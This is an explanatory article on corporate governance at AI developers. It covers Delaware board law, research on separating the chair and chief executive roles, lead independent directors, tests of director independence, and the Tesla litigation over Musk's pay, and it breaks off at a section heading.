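# Board structure and the separation of chair and chief executive at AI developers

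## What do a board, its chair and its independent directors do?

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee its business. The board appoints a chief executive to run the company and can dismiss that person. One director, the chair, leads the board, sets its agenda and runs its meetings. At many US companies the chief executive is also the chair, an arrangement that investors and lawyers call combined roles and researchers call "CEO duality".

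The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have very different governance structures. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the directors. Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, each have a founder who is chair, chief executive and controlling shareholder. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon are structured more like other large companies, though Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes. At all of these companies, ordinary company law is the starting point for determining who can challenge, overrule or remove the people in charge.

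### The chain of authority

Shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and remove the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so the rules that usually apply are in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter. The board manages the business or directs the people who do. It acts by a majority vote of the directors present, if enough attend (normally more than half of the full board). The bylaws or the board set the terms on which executives hold office, and *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, lists hiring and firing executive officers among the board's decisions. The holders of a majority of the votes can remove any or all of the directors without giving a reason.

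Shareholders do not run a company, though people like to think they do, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. Every US state has a rule to this effect. Even a shareholder with most of the votes has to work through the board, so an owner who wants a new chief executive needs directors who are willing to appoint one. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (Delaware Litigation, 2015) describes a case in which a majority shareholder tried to appoint a company's officers directly, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, struck the attempt down.

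A company's charter, its founding document, can change parts of this. Some companies have a staggered board, on which only some seats come up for election each year. Shareholders can normally remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, which means misconduct or something close to it. A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. The largest investors therefore do not always choose the board. Through shares of this kind, a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its directors.

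### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of someone who controls other people's property to put those people's interests first. In Delaware, this consists of a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. Under the duty of loyalty, directors may not use their position to benefit themselves, and must try in good faith to ensure that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. Under the duty of care, they must inform themselves before making decisions and read critically what managers give them.

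Judges enforce these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if the directors made it carefully and in good faith and most of them had no conflict of interest. The rule protects a board that dismisses its chief executive as well as one that considers doing so and wrongly decides against it. Whether executives face a real check therefore depends much less on judges than on the directors and whoever elects them.

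Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires the company to report to shareholders on the benefit at least every two years. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may weigh the interests of employees or the public only so far as this helps shareholders financially.

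In July 2026 the Court of Chancery issued its first written ruling on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors in a change of control. MPower Financing, a lender to international students, had run short of cash and accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available in such a deal. The judge held that this duty does not apply to directors who must balance several interests, and he dismissed the suit. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), he left open whether a modified form of close review might apply. The plaintiffs had challenged only the search for a better price and had not alleged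 that the directors ignored the public benefit.

So far, the public benefit corporation form has given directors more discretion than it has taken away. A director's decision about how to balance competing interests stands if the director was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. The public benefit's intended beneficiaries cannot sue over such a decision. Only shareholders can, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, they would need a stake of roughly $10 billion.

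### The chair and the lead independent director

Formally, the chair is one director among several, with one vote unless the charter grants more. The chair's power comes from running the board's procedures. Most directors work part-time and know the company largely through the papers they receive and the executives they hear. Whoever sets the agenda, chooses the papers and decides who attends therefore controls much of what directors know when they vote. The chair usually also has a large say in succession, if only by deciding when the board discusses it.

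An independent chair has none of the ties to the company or its managers that the applicable rules forbid. An executive chair works for the company as well as leading its board, and is often the previous chief executive staying on. *CEOs who are also board chairs are the problem not the solution* (Colvin, 2025) called such a person the real chief executive without the title. *CEO/Chair Leadership* (Marchis-Mouren, 2026), a study for the business research group The Conference Board, cites research showing that the outgoing chief executive has become executive chair in roughly half of US handovers since 2020, but that these appointments last just over two years on average. Colvin's description may still fit that period, because the new chief executive answers to a board that the old one leads.

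Directors and staff can find it hard to contradict a chair who founded the company, even if that chair holds no executive job. Among the public companies in Spencer Stuart's *Pulse Survey Board Leader Succession*, 47% of non-independent chairs were former chief executives and 14% were founders.

Where the chair is not independent, boards usually name a lead independent director. This director leads the independent directors when they meet without executives, passes their views to the chair, comments on agendas and meeting schedules, and talks to shareholders when needed. Lead directors have much less power over the agenda than a chair who sets it, so boards pay them less. Anderson, Thornton and Daum (2025) found in *2025 U.S. Board Index* that independent chairs in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, received an average of $172,867 on top of a director's normal pay, while lead or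 presiding directors received $51,011.

Citigroup's board revived the debate over combining the roles in October 2025, when it made its chief executive, Jane Fraser, chair as well. Charles Elson, a governance scholar at the University of Delaware, told Colvin that it makes no sense for the person under supervision to lead the supervisors. Citigroup replied that its lead independent director runs the sessions where directors assess her performance without managers present. This answers Elson's objection for the assessment, but not for the rest of the board's business, where the chief executive now leads the discussion. Companies that combine the roles tend to cite the chief executive's knowledge of the business and better communication between managers and the board. Research on whether the choice affects company performance is mixed.

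### How common separation is

Most large US companies now separate the roles of chair and chief executive, but most of the very largest do not. Anderson and colleagues found that 61% of S&P 500 boards separated them in 2025, up from 48% in 2015 and 27% in 2004. Marchis-Mouren's figures for 2025 imply 58% for the S&P 500 and 66% for the Russell 3000, which covers nearly the whole US stock market. Among the top 100 companies, however, 53% combine the roles, according to the survey in IR Impact's *Use of the word ‘diversity’ in corporate disclosures drops sharply in 2025* (2026). The law firm Shearman found that 80 of the top 100 combined them in 2003 and 54 did in 2022, so if the two lists are comparable, the move toward separation in this group has stalled. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among these largest companies.

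A separate chair is not always independent. Anderson and colleagues found independent chairs on 42% of S&P 500 boards, which leaves about 19% with a chair who is neither the chief executive nor independent.

The board normally decides whether to combine the roles of chair and chief executive. Of the S&P 500 companies that disclosed a policy in 2025, 79% left their directors free to combine or separate them. Boards rarely give both jobs to a new chief executive (3 of 65 successions that year), so combined roles tend to go to chief executives who have already established themselves. Shareholders who disagree with the board can put a proposal to a vote, but average support is in the low 30s per cent, and Marchis-Mouren lists only three that passed from 2020 on, the last in 2021. Such proposals may also become harder to bring, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator,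 proposed in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) to scrap the federal rule on them and leave the matter to state law and company documents.

### Committees

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. An audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. A pay committee decides what the chief executive earns and on what conditions. A nominations committee proposes new directors, so it helps pick the people who will later judge the chief executive. When a deal would benefit a controlling shareholder, the board may form a temporary committee of disinterested directors. If this committee has the authority to negotiate and reject the deal, and approves it properly, Delaware law can shield the deal from a later suit.

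A safety committee is a newer, optional addition. The OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee. Delaware law lets a board delegate nearly all of its management powers to a committee, or almost none, so it is hard to tell a committee's powers from its title. A safety committee might be able to stop the release of an AI model, or only to advise against it.

### Four questions, and an invented board

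A leader is accountable when he or she must explain decisions to someone who is informed and who can impose a consequence, up to dismissal. Directors who have the votes to dismiss a chief executive, but who see only what the chief executive chooses to show them, do not meet that description. Nor does a well-informed director whom the chief executive's allies can always outvote. Four questions bring out how a given company stands:

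1. Who chairs the board?
2. Who elects and removes the directors?
3. Who can remove the chief executive?
4. What happened when someone tested that power?

The last is there because a power that exists on paper may fail when somebody tries to use it.

Tarn AI is an invented developer, a Delaware company whose seven directors all stand for election every year. Its founder is chief executive and has 15% of the votes. She and her head of research are on the board, and the other five directors are independent. The company's testers report that a new model can break into computer networks, and the founder wants to release it anyway.

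| | Independent chair | Founder takes the chair | Founder also gains 55% of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chairs the board? | An independent director | The founder | The founder |
| Who elects and removes the directors? | Shareholders, none with a majority | Shareholders, none with a majority | The founder |
| Who can remove the chief executive? | Any four directors | Any four directors | Any four directors, until she replaces them |
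| What happens in the test? | The board hears the testers and decides | The board may never hear of the report | The board can dismiss her, and she can return |

An independent chair puts the testers' report on the agenda and has their head present it. The chair then asks the two executives to leave so the other five directors can talk. If they lose confidence in the founder, they can dismiss her with four of the board's seven votes, even if one of the five sides with her. She would stay on the board unless her contract required her to resign her seat, because shareholders decide whether to remove a director.

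When the founder becomes chair, she gains no votes, but she can now present the report for decision, bury it in a long update or leave it out. If she buries or omits it, the independent directors have to learn about the problem from somebody else. A lead independent director who can call meetings without her and speak to staff directly might find out in time, but one who can only comment on the agenda probably would not, because it would contain no sign of the problem.

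Then the founder gains 55% of the votes, by buying shares or through a class of shares with extra votes. The five directors can still validly dismiss her. She cannot reappoint herself, but she can remove all five at the next shareholders' meeting, or sooner if the charter lets shareholders act in writing, and elect replacements who will give her the job back. A staggered board would slow her down, because she could not remove directors without cause and would have to wait for their seats to come up two or three at a time. The directors know this before they vote, and some will decide that a dismissal is not worth the trouble. Returning the chair to an independent director would get the testers' report back on the agenda, but the founder could still have her dismissal reversed.

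## Does separating the chair from the chief executive make leaders more accountable?

Moving Tarn AI's chair to an independent director changed what the other directors heard about the new model, but not how many votes they needed to dismiss the founder. Researchers have studied the effects of separation at real companies since at least the early 1990s, mostly by comparing profits and share prices. Those comparisons don't settle whether separation makes leaders more accountable, because a company can earn excellent returns under a chief executive nobody could remove, and a board can dismiss a bad one and still lose money the next year.

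On average, separating the roles makes little measurable difference to returns. Research on dismissals is more limited but more favourable to separation, because chief executives who also chair the board seem less likely to lose their jobs after poor results. It is unclear how much of this protection comes from holding the chair, since boards tend to give the chair to chief executives they already trust.

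### Two theories of what a chair is for

The case for separation rests on agency theory, which treats executives as agents who run a business with other people's money and may put themselves first. The economists Fama and Jensen argued in 1983 that large organisations contain this problem by having managers propose and carry out decisions while the board approves them and checks the results. In 1993 Jensen concluded that companies should separate the chair from the chief executive, because the chair oversees the chief executive's hiring, firing, assessment and pay, and nobody can oversee their own without considering their own interests.

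According to stewardship theory, most executives want the company to do well, so a board gains more by supporting them than by guarding against them. On this view, one person in both roles gives staff and investors a clear direction, and knows the business better than a part-time chair could.

Brickley, Coles and Jarrell (1997), in *Leadership structure*, added some drawbacks of separation that arise even if executives are selfish. An outside chair has to learn much of what the chief executive already knows, which is a slow and incomplete process. The chair may also be lazy or self-interested, and usually has less money and reputation at stake in the company than the chief executive, so someone has to monitor the chair too. When results are bad, shareholders may struggle to tell which of the two leaders to blame. Alexander Hamilton made much the same argument in 1788 for having one president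 instead of two.

Both camps tend to assume that a separate chair will act as a check on the chief executive. Krause (2016) questioned this in *Being the CEO's boss*. He noted that researchers had for nearly 30 years treated separation as a choice of control over collaboration, yet he quoted a description of the chair's job that includes helping the chief executive succeed. A chair who sees the job that way might never challenge the chief executive. Most studies record only whether two people hold the two titles, so they don't distinguish such a chair from a strict supervisor.

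### Returns, and the selection problem

Brickley and colleagues studied 661 large US companies from a *Forbes* pay survey for 1988. One person was both chair and chief executive at 81% of them, different people held the roles at 14%, and the rest had no chair. Over the next three years, the median return on capital was almost identical, at 12.6% a year with combined roles and 12.4% with separate ones. Median share returns were higher with combined roles (13.5% a year against 9.1%), but most of the differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers compared each company with others in its industry. They also found no systematic effect on share prices when 264 companies announced between 1984 and 1991 that they were splitting or combining the roles.

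The same data show why such comparisons can mislead. Of the 93 companies with separate roles, only 17 had a chair who had never worked for the company or an affiliate. At most of the others, the previous chief executive had stayed on as chair for a while so that the board could watch the successor at work, which researchers call "passing the baton". Brickley and colleagues followed 50 fairly new chief executives who were not yet chair. Within five years, 24 had become chair and seven had left both the job and the board. The median share return during their time as chief executive without the chair was 5.4% a year for those who later became chair and minus 28.4% for those who left.

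Simple comparisons of combined and separate roles have a selection problem. Successful chief executives are made chair and unsuccessful ones leave without the title, so these comparisons may credit the combined role with success that preceded it. Crises can add to the distortion. Citigroup, Bank of America and AIG all separated the roles after the financial crisis of 2008–2009, as Colvin recounts, and all three have since recombined them. Anyone comparing banks in 2010 would have found separate chairs at some of the worst-damaged ones.

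López-Iturriaga and co-authors (2025) studied 4,600 listed companies in 37 countries between 2012 and 2021. Older, larger and financially stronger companies were less likely to separate the roles, while companies that did well on the stock market were more likely to. This selection could make combined roles look better in a simple comparison of accounting profits, and separate roles look better in one of share prices.

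One way around the problem is to study an event that no company chose. Yang and Zhao (2014), in *CEO duality and firm performance*, used the 1989 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States, which changed the competition that companies faced. When competition changed, companies whose chief executive also chaired the board outperformed the others by 3–4%. The gap was wider where information was hard to pass on, as stewardship theory would predict, and where governance was otherwise better. *When Does CEO Duality Add Value?*, an anonymous conference paper, also compared companies before and after a shock to competition, and estimated that combining the roles raised company value by 6.0%.

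A treaty cannot have been a board's response to its own chief executive's bad year, so this design deals with one form of selection, but it does not make the two groups of companies alike. In Brickley and colleagues' 1988 sample, the median chief executive had held the job for 6.9 years where the roles were combined and 2.9 years where they were separate. Unless Yang and Zhao's comparison fully controlled for experience, some of the advantage they found for combined roles may have come from having an experienced chief executive when competition increased.

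Taken together, the many studies of returns give no general reason to prefer either structure. *CEO Duality A Review and Research Agenda* (Krause, Semadeni and Cannella, 2014) reviews more than 20 years of research, during which boards' use of combined roles rose and fell and researchers' ideas about it became more complex. In *CEO-Board Chair Separation*, a summary for company directors, Semadeni (2013) wrote that this research had reached only one overall conclusion, that companies do no better or worse when the chief executive chairs the board than when an independent director does. Krause cites a 1998 meta-analysis of earlier studies by Dan Dalton and colleagues among the evidence that neither structure has a clear advantage. Dalton and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the lack of a relationship between board structure and performance was unusually consistent. FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that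 promotes long-term investing, takes a similar view in *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate* (2026). It says combined roles sometimes go with weaker results, but largely because of other governance problems.

Combining the roles can have real effects even if the average effect is near zero. In *Competition for Managers and Corporate Governance*, Acharya, Gabarro and Volpin (2016) examined the periods around a change of chief executive separately from other periods. Combined roles were associated with better performance around a handover and worse performance at other times, and the two cancelled out. They argue that companies offer the chair to attract skilled candidates. If so, a company barred from combining the roles might lose its preferred candidate, while one that keeps them combined might perform worse every year afterwards.

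*Firms' Rationales for CEO Duality* measured how share prices moved when companies disclosed their reasons for combining the roles of chair and chief executive. When the reason was "unified leadership", investors reacted badly at large, complex companies but well at smaller, simpler ones and at those in fast-changing, competitive markets.

### Is a chief executive who chairs the board harder to remove?

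Researchers can measure accountability more directly by checking whether chief executives are more likely to leave after a bad year than after a good one, as they should be if the board is doing its job. Goyal and Park (2002) found in *Board leadership structure and CEO turnover* that this link between performance and departure was significantly weaker when one person held both roles. They concluded that boards without independent leadership find it difficult to remove chief executives who perform badly.

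Boards can still force out a leader who is both chair and chief executive. Brickley and colleagues list five large companies whose boards had recently done so: Eastman Kodak, General Motors, IBM, American Express and Westinghouse. Critics replied that more independent boards would have acted sooner, which is roughly what one would expect from Goyal and Park's result.

The practice of passing the baton offers another explanation for that result. The board is often still deciding whether to keep a chief executive who doesn't hold the chair, while one who does has usually passed that test. After seven good years, directors may reasonably treat one bad year as bad luck. This would weaken the link between performance and departures even if the title gave its holder no protection.

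Research on how boards change over time is consistent with both explanations. *CEO-Board Dynamics*, by Graham, Kim and Leary, uses records from 1920 to 2011 to follow the same companies and chief executives over many years. The longer chief executives stayed, the more likely they were to become chair and the less independent their boards became. Independence fell faster after strong results. Chief executives therefore seem to gain some of their power over the board by performing well, but they may keep it after their performance declines.

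*The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality* (2021) compared companies that combined the roles only after a probation period with similar companies. Accounting performance did not decline in the years after the roles were combined. Share returns began to lag after two years in industries where companies resemble one another, but not in industries where they differ more and a board has more to learn about its chief executive. The paper found no sign that boards had combined the roles for bad reasons, but it did find a potential for entrenchment later. A board could therefore have good reasons to make its chief executive chair and still find three years later that the person had become too hard to challenge.

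In the Russell 3000, Marchis-Mouren found that people with combined roles had held them for 9.9 years on average between 2020 and 2025, compared with 7.7 years for chief executives in general. FCLTGlobal also found a strong correlation between combined roles and long tenure. These findings don't show whether combining the roles leads to longer tenure or the reverse, because boards give the chair to chief executives who last, and holding it may then help them stay.

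Not every removal is good for the company. Firth, Wong and Yang (2014), in *The double-edged sword of CEO/chairperson duality in corporatized state-owned firms*, studied top managers in China and found that those who held both roles left highly profitable companies less often. Replacing them would probably have done harm. Combining the roles can protect a good executive from a board that panics or gives in to outside pressure, though it can also protect a failing one.

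Goyal and Park's study still provides the most direct support for agency theory on this point. In it, combined roles are associated with weaker discipline, and the theory offers a plausible reason why. Measuring how much the title itself contributes would require a setting in which boards were assigned their chairs at random or by mandate.

### Taking the chair away from a sitting chief executive

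Campaigners for separation usually want the chief executive to stay on and an independent director to take the chair. Only five of the 102 splits that Brickley and colleagues found in the press kept the same chief executive under a new chair, so their finding about share prices provides little evidence about that reform.

*Apprentice, Departure, and Demotion* (Krause and Semadeni, 2013) sorts splits between the chair and chief executive roles into three kinds. It covers 309 splits made between 2003 and 2005 at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US companies.

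| Kind of split | What changes | Cases | Recombined the next year | Later performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | The chief executive keeps the chair and a successor takes the other job | 201 | 28% | No clear effect |
| Departure | The chief executive leaves and two people take the jobs | 77 | 17% | No clear effect |
| Demotion | The chief executive stays and an independent director takes the chair | 31 | 10% | Better after poor results, worse after good ones |

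Struggling companies tend to recover somewhat whatever their boards do, and successful ones tend to slip. Apprentice and departure splits made no difference beyond this, but demotions did. Semadeni gives the example of a company whose shares had lost 4% in a year. After a demotion, its shareholders could expect to gain about 6% the next year. At companies that had been doing well, a demotion was followed by a sharp fall.

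With only 31 demotions, a few unusual companies could account for much of this. Selection is also a concern. The researchers found that poor performance did not generally lead companies to split the roles, which makes it less likely that they were simply observing companies in trouble. But *Last dance or second chance?* (2013) reported that the three kinds of split differed in the company's earlier performance, the board's independence and how much of a career the chief executive had left. A board willing to demote its chief executive may well be willing to make other changes at the same time, which could explain the recovery.

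Splitting the roles under investor pressure seems to produce worse financial results. In *CEO and board chair roles*, Dey, Engel and Liu (2011) found that companies that did so had lower share returns at the announcement and performed worse afterwards. To address selection, they used each company's economic characteristics to predict whether it would combine the roles. The results were worse at companies that looked best suited to combined roles, as one would expect if the split itself did damage. But investors may have targeted companies whose problems did not yet show up in those characteristics, which would make a split look harmful when it was not.

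None of this settles whether a split made the chief executive easier to hold to account. A board that demotes a chief executive by taking away the chair is already holding that person to account. At Bank of America in April 2009, a majority of shareholders voted for a binding rule that separated the roles. Kenneth Lewis lost the chair, and by the end of the year he had in effect been forced to resign as chief executive. The vote may have mattered more than the new structure, because it showed directors that shareholders had lost confidence in him.

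### Can a lead independent director do the same job?

Like Citigroup, many companies defend combining the roles by pointing to a lead independent director. Among S&P 500 companies that combined the roles and gave reasons in 2025, 64% did so, according to Marchis-Mouren. Vanguard and BlackRock, two of the largest fund managers, largely accept this argument. Both say that either an independent chair or a lead independent director can provide independent leadership, and they seldom support proposals to separate the roles unless they have serious concerns about the board. By contrast, ISS, the largest firm advising investors on how to vote, generally supports proposals for an independent chair.

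At a 2008 conference, a non-executive chair gave an independent chair ten out of ten and a lead director "about a 4". In *Do Lead Directors Enhance Monitoring by the Board?*, Chen and Ma (2017) quote this remark and test whether lead directors improve board monitoring, using S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2015. They ignored job titles, which can mislead, and counted someone as a lead director only if the board had assigned at least one duty beyond running the sessions that independent directors hold without executives. Beam's "lead director" in 2004 only ran those sessions, whereas Caterpillar's "presiding director" in 2011 also set the board's agendas and reviewed the information it received.

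The first comparison was between companies that had created the role of lead director and similar companies that had not. If a company's share performance relative to its industry fell from the 75th percentile to the 25th, its chief executive was 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points more likely to be forced out if the company had a lead director. That is a large difference, because the average probability of being forced out in any year was 3.3%.

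Boards that create a lead director role may already be tougher, so Chen and Ma also used two occasions when outsiders pushed companies to create one. In 2004 ISS decided to stop automatically supporting independent-chair proposals at companies that combined the chair and chief executive roles but had a lead director with clear duties. The number of companies in the sample with combined roles and a lead director rose from 64 to 200 in a year. In 2010 the SEC began requiring companies with combined roles to disclose whether they had a lead independent director and why, and the number rose from 328 to 496.

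After each change, forced departures followed poor results more closely at companies that had combined roles and no lead director beforehand. After the ISS change, the probability of a forced departure for the same fall in share performance rose by about 1.0 percentage points more at these companies than at companies with separate roles. After the SEC rule, it rose by about 1.2 points more.

This is better evidence of cause than the studies of combined roles, but it has weaknesses. A plain regression on the same data showed no significant link, so the result depends on how the researchers handled selection. They classed a departure as forced if the chief executive was 55 or younger, which counts a 50-year-old who leaves for a better job and misses a 60-year-old whom the board dismisses. The SEC rule also made companies disclose more about pay and risk, and the added scrutiny may have made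 boards stricter with or without a lead director. Most importantly, Chen and Ma compared having a lead director with having none, so they did not show that a lead director is as good as an independent chair.

Their analysis of nearly 28,000 individual duties is more useful for judging a particular company. Giving a lead director control over meetings and agendas, or over the flow of information, made forced departures follow poor results more closely after both the SEC rule and the ISS change. The right to hire outside experts mattered only after the SEC rule, and being the contact for shareholders only after the ISS change. A general duty to oversee management had no clear effect. A lead director seems to make a difference by acting as an independent chair would, calling meetings the chief executive would rather avoid and making sure the directors know what each meeting is for.

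Giving one director these powers creates a risk that a chief executive who wins over the lead director will have less trouble with the other independent directors, who have come to rely on that person. An independent chair presents the same risk. Judging by Chen and Ma's evidence, a lead director who controls the agenda and the information can provide at least part of the check that an independent chair would, but one who only runs the sessions without executives probably adds little.

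### How well the findings apply to AI developers

Most of these studies cover listed US companies whose shares are spread among many investors. Microsoft and Amazon roughly fit that description, but Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic do not. Researchers have not tested what a separate chair adds where a founder, a foundation or a trust takes the place of dispersed shareholders.

Founders may also behave differently from the professional managers who make up most of the samples. Among the 50 chief executives that Brickley and colleagues followed, five were still in the job after five years without having become chair. In each case the chair was a founder, co-founder or long-serving officer with a substantial shareholding, so separating the roles had not put an outsider in charge of supervision. Marchis-Mouren notes that combined roles have lasted better in parts of the technology industry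 than elsewhere, and suggests that the influence of large owners and continuity of leadership may be among the reasons.

Even the financial findings support different conclusions about AI companies. Their business is technical and competition changes quickly, and Yang and Zhao found an advantage for combined roles under those conditions. But the largest AI companies are also complex and hard to supervise, and investors in companies like that reacted badly to the argument for unified leadership.

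The bigger difficulty is that the studies measure returns to shareholders, or whether a board acts after shareholders lose money. If an AI developer released a dangerous model and its shares rose, the outcome would count as a success in every study here. Brickley and colleagues were reassured that the chief executive usually has the most to lose if the company does badly. This incentive protects people outside the company much less, and a chief executive with a large shareholding may be more eager to release a profitable model.

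Directors may also find it harder to learn of a safety failure than a financial one. They can see a share price fall even if the chief executive tells them nothing, but a worrying test result, like the one at Tarn AI, may never reach them. Control over agendas and information may therefore matter more for safety than it did for the dismissals that Chen and Ma studied, although nobody has yet measured this.

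## What makes a director independent, and does independence matter?

US companies face two tests of whether a director is independent. Stock exchanges check for a list of disqualifying jobs, payments and family ties. Delaware judges also consider friendships, personal wealth and favours, and ask whether the director could decide a particular matter fairly. Antonio Gracias was Tesla's lead independent director when its board approved a record pay award for Elon Musk in 2018, but a judge later found that he was not independent of Musk.

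Boards with more independent directors seem more willing to dismiss a failing chief executive, though on average their companies perform no better. The effect on dismissals is weaker when directors have social ties to the chief executive or joined after the chief executive took over. Many people who understand AI have money in another AI company, and directors without such ties may not know enough to question what an AI developer's executives tell them.

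### The stock exchange tests

The New York Stock Exchange requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent. A director qualifies only if the board finds that they have no material relationship with the company, and some ties disqualify a director whatever the board thinks. Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft list their shares, has similar rules.

| Tie that rules a director out | NYSE | Nasdaq |
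|---|---|---|
| Employment | The director worked for the company, or a close relative was an executive officer, in the last three years | Same |
| Direct payments | More than $120,000 in any 12 months of the last three years, apart from board fees and pensions | Same |
| Business with the director's firm | In any of the last three years, payments either way exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is more | In this year or the last three, payments either way exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more |
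| Audit | The director is a partner or employee of the company's auditor, or worked on its audit in the last three years | Similar |

The limits on business dealings are generous when the other firm is very large. Suppose an executive at a cloud provider with $100 billion in annual revenue joins the board of an AI developer that rents the provider's computers. She would pass the NYSE payment test as long as the developer paid her employer no more than $2 billion a year, and the Nasdaq test up to $5 billion. The board would still have to decide that the relationship was not material, but its members would be her colleagues.

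Both exchanges mainly look at a director's distance from the company and its managers. Under NYSE rules, even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director, and neither exchange's list of disqualifying ties includes friendship with the chief executive or a stake in a competitor. Past employment at the company stops being disqualifying after three years, so a finance chief who retired in 2026 could qualify as independent in 2029.

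Some companies do not have to follow all of the rules. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominations committees, but it still needs an independent audit committee. A newly listed company has a year to reach an independent majority. Unlisted companies such as OpenAI can define independence for themselves.

### How Delaware judges approach it

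A Delaware judge asks whether a director is too beholden to someone with an interest in a decision to judge it on its merits. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a shareholder of the games company Zynga sued over share sales by insiders, including its founder, Mark Pincus. The Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of three directors. One co-owned a private plane with Pincus. The other two were partners in the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which owned part of Zynga and had invested in a company that Pincus's wife co-founded. One of these partners, John Doerr, was also a long-standing director of Alphabet.

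Gratitude can compromise a director's independence as much as money can. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a director of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries owed his career there to the chief executive's family, which had also helped to get a college building named after him. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this gave reason to doubt he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive. Ordinary friendship is usually not enough. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the same court held that moving in the same social circles as Martha Stewart did not make directors of her company dependent on her.

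Judges made all three rulings early in a case, when they had only the shareholder's allegations to consider. The dispute over Musk's pay went to a full trial, so it shows in much more detail how directors with ties to a chief executive behave.

### Tesla's directors and Elon Musk

In January 2018 Tesla's board offered Musk, then its chair and chief executive, options over 12% of the company's shares if Tesla met a series of targets. The plan was worth up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median for comparable companies. A shareholder, Richard Tornetta, brought a derivative suit. The head of the Court of Chancery ruled for him in *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024), finding that Musk had controlled the board's decision even though he held only 21.9% of the votes. She based this finding partly on his ties to the other directors.

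| Director | Tie to Musk | McCormick's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimbal Musk | Brother | Not independent |
| Antonio Gracias | Over $1 billion invested in companies Musk controlled; joint family holidays | Not independent |
| James Murdoch | Long-time friend; recruited to the board during a shared holiday | Not independent |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | At least $75 million in Musk's other companies; 15-year relationship | Beholden to Musk over this award |
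| Robyn Denholm | "Life-changing" pay as a Tesla director | Beholden to Musk over this award |
| Brad Buss | Director's pay that made up much of his wealth | Beholden to Musk over this award |
| Linda Johnson Rice | None of concern | No compromising ties |

McCormick relied heavily on behaviour when judging the three directors in the middle of the range. Ehrenpreis chaired the pay committee, on which Gracias, Denholm and Buss also sat. He testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things". Musk proposed the size of the award, and when he later reduced it, he said he was negotiating against himself. Musk changed either the timetable or the terms just before six of the ten meetings about the plan. The committee never compared the award with what similar companies paid. The directors worried that Musk was spending too much time on his other companies, but nobody asked him to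 commit any particular amount of time to Tesla.

McCormick also described a kind of dependence that would not appear on a list of directors' ties. Directors who believe that a chief executive is irreplaceable may defer to that person, even without a personal connection, because they fear what would happen if he or she left. Tesla's general counsel, who had once been Musk's divorce lawyer, said that asking for a time commitment would have been "like saying goodbye to Elon". The founders of several AI companies have a similar standing with their investors and staff, so directors at those companies may well feel the same pressure.

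Tesla separated its chair and chief executive later in 2018, after the SEC made Musk give up the chair in a settlement over one of his tweets. His brother proposed Robyn Denholm as the new chair. She declined at first but accepted after Musk asked her to reconsider. The settlement also required a committee of independent directors to oversee Musk's public statements and managers' conflicts of interest. Denholm later testified that she did not know whether the committee received reports about those conflicts. Musk decided for himself which tweets needed a lawyer's approval. Even with a separate chair, the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick saw little sign that the board could restrain him.

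Of the votes cast by shareholders other than the Musk brothers, 73% had approved the award. McCormick gave that vote little weight because Tesla had wrongly told shareholders that key directors were independent. She cancelled the award and refused to change her ruling after shareholders approved it again in 2024.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award on 19 December 2025 in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. The court held that cancelling it was the wrong remedy, because Musk had already met the targets and nobody could give him back six years of work. It awarded the shareholder $1. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025), the court also cut the fee that the shareholder's lawyers had won at trial.

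The Delaware Supreme Court did not decide whether the directors were independent, whether Musk controlled the decision or whether the award was fair. The justices had "varying views" on those questions, according to the opinion as quoted in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package* (O'Connell, 2025). McCormick's findings about the directors therefore remain the most detailed account of the case, but the higher court has neither endorsed nor rejected them.

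### The exchange tests gain weight in court

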